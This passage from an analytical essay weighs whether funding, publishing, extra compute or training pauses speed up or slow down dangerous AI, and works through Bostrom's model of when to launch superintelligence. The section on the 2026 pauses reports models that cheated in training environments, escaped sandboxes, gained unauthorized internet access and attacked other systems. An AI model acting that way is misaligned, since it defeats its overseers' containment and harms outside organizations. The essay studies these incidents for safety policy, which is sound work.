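- 25 thought the plan was positive or leaned that way;
- one leaned negative;
- four had no idea.

Respondents found the question harder than one would guess from these totals. Only 16 had liked the idea at first, and 11 had felt torn. They were also told to ignore what else the money and staff time could have achieved. One enthusiastic respondent thought there was a 50% chance that the person running the program could have been doing something better.

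Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 would still have supported it. Bias is a more serious worry. A critic pointed out that the survey's sender was a senior employee of a major funder of the field, and that she chose the recipients, opened by saying she wanted to launch the program, and could see who gave which answer. People who might one day apply to that funder had a reason to answer favorably. The critic thought an independent party should have run it.

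Some reservations were about how the money would be spent. One respondent who leaned positive would have objected to a $5 million run to train models on many game environments, but thought fine-tuning runs under $1 million were probably fine. An undecided respondent feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding when they revealed a dangerous ability.

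The funder launched both programs and excluded projects to build more capable agents, but this didn't avoid the problem entirely. Its staff explained in a webinar that people who build a benchmark usually put some work into an agent that can show what current models can do, though the staff expected measurement to take most of the effort.

### Publication

Publishing an idea advances the field by at most the time others would have needed to find it. That time can be weeks or decades, which matters a lot when deciding whether to publish evaluation results, agent designs or new algorithms.

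**Evaluation results.** Supporters of early agents made what they called a wild guess that the benefit of sharing information about AI's capabilities is 5 to 10 times the harm from the resulting acceleration. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions with it, and governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. The people pushing AI forward fastest learn the least from published results because they already know the models well. Supporters also thought that recent progress had come mostly from scale and efficiency, which don't require detailed knowledge of what the models can do.

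They believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 19% if nobody pulls a lever, so cutting it by just a tenth would lower it by 1.9 percentage points. One evaluation might supply a hundredth of the understanding needed for that cut. It would be worth publishing if it brought both kinds of AI forward by less than about five days. The supporters' guess implies that it would bring them forward by half a day to a day.

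One reader worried that companies would compete for the best score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluators had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Results without model names keep most of their value for governments, which mainly need to know what AI can do.

Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently discovered that language models do better when they reason in writing. Others built tools like Auto-GPT several times before such tools worked well. Publishing an agent design of this kind probably speeds up AI development by weeks.

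The supporters argued for sharing small improvements in agent design only where these were hard to separate from an evaluation. Their estimate of 5 to 10 was about capability information in general and didn't depend on agents being safe. Their second, independent reason not to worry much about speeding agents up was that readable agents are relatively safe. Developers now train agents by reinforcement learning, so a published design is more likely to include training tasks and methods for rewarding success. Publishing these tasks and methods helps people build agents whose reasoning may be hard to read, so the second reason is much weaker in their case.

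**New algorithms.** Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, asks researchers not to publish ideas that could help build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and asks their managers not to base pay, hiring and promotion on open publications. He points out that companies in almost every other industry, such as SpaceX, publish far less than AI companies.

Byrnes follows his own advice and doesn't explain in public why he thinks language models will fall short. If his ideas are wrong, people lose little by not hearing them, and if they are right, publishing them could help someone build the dangerous kind of AI sooner. He makes exceptions where publication helps safety enough. He doesn't expect his appeal to delay dangerous AI much, but says he has no better ideas.

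His argument is strongest for insights that researchers could miss for a long time. An algorithm that nobody else would find for ten years could make AI arrive up to ten years sooner, and no one can withdraw the algorithm afterward.

Secrecy works less well for methods that companies already use in their products. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese developers save about seven months by closely following the leading American companies, even though those companies keep many of their newest methods secret. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models, which anyone can download, so their current lag of six or seven months also roughly indicates how soon everyone gets a new ability.

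Whoever is ahead determines when general capability arrives. When the leading company publishes a method, it mainly helps its rivals catch up, which changes who gets there first more than when. An outsider who publishes something the leaders don't know can make general capability arrive sooner. Secrecy about new algorithms may therefore matter most among academics and independent researchers, whose careers often depend on publishing.

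### Compute

The same chips can train a tool, run an agent or simulate evolution, so even people who want to accelerate deep learning do not want to accelerate general-purpose hardware.

More compute speeds up a route only if that route is short of compute. Simulated evolution would need enormous amounts. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would need very little, and expects GPT-4-scale compute to be plenty and perhaps far more than necessary. If he is right, cheaper chips would do little to make brain-like AI arrive sooner, but they would let people run many more copies of it once it existed.

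Supporters of early agents expected faster software progress now to be partly offset by slower progress later, but thought that speeding up hardware by a day would bring powerful AI forward by more than a day. Chipmaking is already a huge industry, so more spending would yield few easy improvements. A faster chip also speeds up every later experiment.

If hardware had a give-back of −0.25, an invented figure, speeding it up by a year would bring both tools and agents forward by 15 months and lose 1.75 points in the worked example. A software advance that sped both up by a year but gave half of that back would lose 0.70 points.

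A company that buys more of today's chips uses up some of its own room to grow, while a new factory or a better chip design gives every company more room.

Compute is also easier to take away than knowledge. The owner of a data center can decide each day who may use it, and a government can restrict chip sales or cap the size of training runs. That makes limits on compute attractive to people who want to slow AI down, but such limits may speed up something else.

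### A pause on giant training runs

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes thought no one could judge such a pause without a view on which route leads to transformative AI. He considered a pause probably good if language models are enough, maybe good if a somewhat broader class of systems is enough, and probably counterproductive if transformative AI requires something outside that class.

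His reason is that each route has a different bottleneck. If language models suffice, the main bottleneck is scale, and a pause on scaling would delay developers. If they need a different algorithm, somebody has to discover it first. Scaling and algorithm research draw on the same money and talent, so researchers barred from training bigger models will put more effort into finding better methods. Existing computers could then be enough to run whatever they find.

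In June 2026 Byrnes added that he basically stands by this, but regrets saying language models would "plateau". He writes that they may keep getting better at some things, as chess programs keep getting better at chess, and still lack abilities that matter.

Whether a pause does more harm than good depends partly on which kind of AI is likely to arrive first. Suppose a one-year pause delays agents built on language models by a year, and a year of preparation is worth the same before any kind of AI. If language models and the unknown algorithm are equally likely to arrive first, the pause does net harm only if it brings the unknown algorithm forward by more than a year. For that to happen, research on algorithms would have to run at more than twice its usual pace during the pause. For someone who gives language models only a 20% chance of arriving first, the threshold is three months, which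 research would reach by running 25% faster.

A pause also makes the unknown algorithm more likely to overtake language models. Byrnes expects that algorithm to be more dangerous because it would probably rely much more on reinforcement learning. When a reader asked whether unknown algorithms might be easier to control, Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with brain-like AI and similar systems, which he thinks he knows something about, rather than with a complete mystery.

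Another reader made the main counter-argument, which was that even if language models never become transformative themselves, better ones help people write code, communicate and do research, including research on new algorithms. A pause would withhold that help and so might delay the dangerous algorithm. The reader also doubted that a pause would redirect much effort, because plenty of people are probably already looking for new algorithms without talking about it.

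Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration and listed others:

| Why a pause might slow new algorithms | Why it might speed them up |
|---|---|
| AI assistants for programming and research would be worse | Giant training runs may distract researchers from finding better algorithms |
| Researchers may need very large runs to find out which algorithms work | A smaller budget would be enough to reach the frontier, so more people could work there |
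| AI companies would have less profit to spend on research | Companies would compete on algorithms instead of size |

He thought, without great confidence, that a pause would probably speed up progress on algorithms on balance. He also thought a first pause might make the next one easier to agree on, or people might remember it as an overreaction. The reader thought a pause that had a stated purpose and produced plenty of safety research would avoid being remembered that way.

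The counter-argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023. Byrnes put AI assistants in the same category as ordinary programming tools, whereas METR's best guess in 2026 was that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. But a pause on larger models would leave people with the assistants they already have and only prevent further improvement, so a short pause would slow algorithmic research much less than METR's estimate suggests.

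Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that companies will turn to new approaches only if scaling stops working. This supports Byrnes's point about redirected effort, because a legal limit on scale could have the same effect. Companies that expect a pause to end in six months will probably wait, so the danger Byrnes describes should grow with the length of the pause.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused the parts of their work in which models act, or learn to act, without enough containment, but they didn't pause scaling itself.

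OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported at the time that smaller-scale training continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

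In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred training from the internet when it resumed on 1 October.

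Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, though some environments still needed manual review (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). It had also frozen all changes to these environments for about a month in the spring and found problems in more than 10% of them.

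Both companies said these environments partly caused their models' misbehavior, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has experimental support for this. It trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was meant to stay in, and attack other organizations' systems. Neither the model before this training nor any of several publicly released models misbehaved as much.

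So these mainly slowed agents. They also affected systems built as tools rather than agents, because developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, which helps both. But a system that answers questions in a sealed environment could keep running when one that used the internet had to stop. OpenAI's new monitoring also mainly slows agents, and its effect is lasting. It applies mostly to models that use tools and takes about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, so a fixed compute budget covers about a sixth less of that activity.

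*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the two companies' decisions, points out that neither came close to a full pause, and that stopping reinforcement learning was plausibly much more expensive than stopping cyber evaluations. OpenAI's pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days, or 25 days in total. In the worked example, delaying generally capable agents everywhere by 25 days, without delaying tools, would gain about 0.16 points. The pauses delayed only one company, so the real gain is smaller.

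The repairs may be worth more than the delay. If better training environments made an agents-first outcome one point safer, that would add 0.6 points. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly said that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than about a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, warns that nothing guarantees they will.

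The effort also went to better uses than Byrnes feared. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. In its spring security drive, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training models to safeguards. A company can direct its own staff this way, but a government that limits the size of training runs has much less control over what researchers do instead.

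### Who decides

A funder who calculates all this carefully might still do harm, because other people are making the same calculation. Suppose speeding up tools by a year would lose 1.40 points, as it does with full spillover, and several funders independently estimate the value of doing so. If their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1.40 points, each funder has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the speed-up is good.

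If any one funder can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The chance that at least one acts is 58% with five funders and 97% with 20. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can arise from honest errors, even when no one is reckless or has bad intentions. If the five funders voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would be about 3%.

Funders who can't vote could each require a higher estimate before acting. To bring the joint chance of a mistake back down to 16%, each of the five would need its own estimate to be above about +1.2 points. They would then also miss some speed-ups that are good.

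The survey on the requests for proposals was meant to work something like a vote, to find out whether most informed people would want to stop the program. Of the 30 respondents, 29 would not have wanted to stop it. The survey was a weaker check than 30 independent estimates, because all the respondents had read the same summary from the same funder, and many had probably learned about AI risk from one another.

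The unilateralist's curse is worst for publication, because anyone who knows an algorithm can release it and nobody can take it back. It also affects grants, though a funder can stop paying. It affects large purchases of compute least, since only a few companies and governments can afford them.

People sometimes excuse a harmful act by saying that someone else would do it anyway. This is often true of building a simple agent design, but the prediction is self-fulfilling if every leading company builds a dangerous system because it expects the others to.

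Withholding research can be a unilateral decision, just as publishing it can. Supporters of sharing evaluation results argue that withholding them could leave governments unprepared, so neither choice is safe by default. This argument is reasonable for evaluations, since one group may be the only one with access to a model before its release. It is less persuasive for algorithms, because someone who withholds an algorithm can still publish it later.

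One optimist is enough to speed AI up, but slowing it down takes cooperation from nearly everyone close to the front. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026. The company had always reserved the right to do so if other developers made no similar promise.

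## What earlier or later arrival is worth

In the worked example, a year of delay is good if it makes catastrophe less likely. But about 62 million people die every year, and medicine developed by advanced AI might save many of them if it came sooner. Anyone deciding how fast to develop AI therefore has to weigh the safety people can gain in a year against the lives and other benefits they lose by waiting.

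Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence tries to work out what earlier or later arrival is worth. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. He counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. *Superintelligence 27* notes that the person-affecting view favors speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

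His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it gave people the full 1,400 years but reached only one person in ten, the limit would be 77%.

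### How long to wait

The more useful question is when to launch, since safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. In the basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. It follows from Bostrom's formula that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

> (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 18.6%.

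He then adds three refinements, one after another. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Benefits discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
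| Extra years also worth less in a longer life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because people who care less about the distant future have less to gain from living for centuries. A better life after launch shortens it, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would make people more likely to reach that future. The last refinement assumes people are more cautious about risking the years they already have. Even then, when waiting is worthwhile, they launch at a risk of roughly one in five.

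In the basic model, the optimal wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the optimal wait is 1.7 years.

However, the model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. If 2.5% of the world's 8 billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths, over three times the actual number. An average of 40 years left doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year, since most people now alive will die decades from now. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, the best wait in the basic model with a 20% initial risk is about 11 years instead of eight months. (It is a little less if we allow for today's population getting older.)

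People also differ in how long they can wait. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after launch, so hurrying brings them no added safety for now. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive even a short delay. Bostrom argues that a society giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favor an earlier launch.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

Waiting reduces the risk most just after general capability arrives, if safety research then speeds up as Bostrom assumes. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that. This is a 48% reduction over the first 1.3 years. If research before general capability arrives reduces the risk by 5% a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

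In one scenario, the initial risk is 50%, general capability is five years away, and research before then reduces the risk by 5% a year. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the capability arrives. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, it is best to get the capability immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. This raises the risk at launch from 20% to 26%, but people get the benefits five years sooner.

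This result depends on the pause. Under the same assumptions, including the discounting and caution about gambling, getting the capability five years earlier raises the expected value by about 3% if the pause happens and lowers it by about 15% if there is no pause at either speed. Someone who considers the pause equally likely at either speed would therefore need to be at least 78% sure of it to justify hurrying, which is a lot of confidence given that companies' current pauses last weeks.

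Bostrom expects that the leading developer could pause most easily by using up its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, enough for perhaps the first and most productive part of the pause.

A longer pause would probably need governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong:

- People might pause too early and be unwilling to do so again when it mattered.
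- Work might move underground or to less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security might push development into the military.
- An overhang of hardware and algorithms might build up.
- A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might need oppressive controls to enforce it.

One commenter on the paper replied that several of these describe a *failed* pause and don't show that a successful one would be bad. That is true, but a government can only choose to attempt a pause. If half of the attempts merely move the work to a less careful developer, the resulting harm counts against the policy.

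### Whose interests count

The main objection to Bostrom's paper is that it ignores everyone who isn't yet alive. In the discussion below the paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting but concern for parents favors hurrying. He agreed that the wish for the world to survive needs a separate analysis, which he hadn't done.

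Another commenter, habryka, wrote that if earlier generations had followed the same advice, they would have gambled humanity's survival on very small chances of living forever, and we might not be here. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain from early life extension than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

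Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and therefore worth working out separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. A sympathetic commenter added that people are having fewer children, and that in one survey most people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

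That answer seems right, and one thought experiment from the discussion supports it. In the first case, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the second, a random 97% of people are certain to die. Survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. The two are equally good in the simplest model, but the second leaves people who could rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it. Yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. Bostrom replied that the simplest model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. His later models add some of what it leaves out.

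Another objection is that the models leave out outcomes worse than death. The commenter cousin_it feared that powerful people might align AI with themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than the models imply.

### Adding future generations

A small concern for future people is enough to change the best time to launch. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

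At the other extreme, we could count only whether humanity survives, roughly as *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* does. Ordinary deaths then don't count against waiting, because other people will be born. The table uses the same 20% initial risk and 10% annual progress.

| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
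| Deaths of living people, at the actual rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes, if likely | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| Extinction from other causes, if unlikely | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

Concern for future generations favors a long wait only if the world is fairly safe without advanced AI. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait slightly less time than someone who counted deaths among people alive today. Aschenbrenner argues, in work Bostrom cites, that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by getting it through a dangerous period sooner.

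### A different price on each route

Bostrom's model applies a single catastrophe risk, and a single schedule for reducing it, to every kind of AI. He deliberately avoids defining AGI or superintelligence precisely. But we can combine his approach with the worked example, where an extra year of preparation raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 percentage points if tools come first and by 2 points if agents do.

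Some people die while others prepare, so we subtract their lost chance of reaching the good outcome. At the actual death rate, this loss is about 0.6 percentage points a year if tools come first and 0.5 if agents do. A year of delay is then slightly harmful before tools but still clearly beneficial before agents. The next table shows the effect, in percentage points, of bringing tools forward by a year. Its first row ignores ordinary deaths.

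| Who counts | Value of a year before tools | Value of a year before agents | No spillover | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.94 | −0.19 | −1.40 |
| Living people, at the actual death rate | −0.1 | +1.5 | +1.24 | +0.22 | −0.84 |
| Living people, at Bostrom's death rate | −1.7 | +0.2 | +1.98 | +1.27 | +0.55 |

Two funders who agree about the race, the dangers and the spillover can still disagree about the grant because they count different people. With a spillover of one half, the grant is good for people now alive but bad for humanity as a whole. With full spillover at the actual death rate, it is bad for both because it also makes agents arrive sooner.

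These figures assume that both kinds of AI would provide the same medical benefits. One commenter argued that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without making it autonomous or fully general. If that is right, tools could save many lives while people took longer to prepare for agents. Bostrom allows that AI without general capability might produce anti-aging treatments, though he doesn't expect large reductions in mortality to come quickly, because clinical trials take time.

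With such treatments, far fewer people would die during a pause. Suppose general capability is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old when the capability arrives but before anyone deploys it. The best pause would then rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. Another critic complained that Bostrom tests cases like this without estimating how likely they are. The complaint is fair, because someone who expected major progress against aging within 20 years would have much less reason to hurry.

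### Two years away or twenty

The value of a year also depends on when general capability would otherwise arrive. Bostrom tries delays of 0, 5, 10 and 20 years, but these are assumptions rather than forecasts. Forecasts cover much of that range. On Zvi's reading of METR's report, full recursive self-improvement is possibly less than a year away. One forecaster gives even odds of self-improving general intelligence by 2029, the memo on whole brain emulation gives 5 to 10 years, and the forecast for LeCun's alternative to language models is at least a decade.

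These forecasts cover more than one event. An AI that improves itself might still lack some abilities that skilled people have, and LeCun was talking about one research plan rather than the whole field. Even so, a funder has to take seriously both arrival within two or three years and arrival much later.

If safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, each year of preparation is worth less than the one before. Suppose the risk from agents is 25% today and falls by a tenth each year. The table shows how much that risk changes, in percentage points, if a lever makes agents arrive six months sooner.

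| Arrival without the lever | Added risk of catastrophe | Gain for living people from less waiting | Net effect for living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 1.10 | 0.27 | −0.83 |
| In 10 years | 0.47 | 0.32 | −0.15 |
| In 20 years | 0.16 | 0.34 | +0.18 |

Speeding up arrival by six months changes the risk almost seven times as much if arrival is two years away as if it is twenty. For living people, the speed-up is harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second. Someone who thinks both dates equally likely should still reject it, because they would lose about 0.3 points on average.

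Preparation may not lose value this steadily. Supporters of early agents believe that research becomes more productive as systems improve. If so, the last months before arrival could be worth more than earlier ones. Amodei's request for an extra year or two is based partly on the same idea.

A speed-up of a few months is also more likely to change which kind comes first if arrival is near, provided the arrival dates are then less uncertain. A short timeline therefore increases both what a funder could gain by helping tools and what they could lose by also helping agents. It also rules out slow interventions, since a research program that takes four years to produce results can't affect which kind arrives first if the first arrival is two years away.
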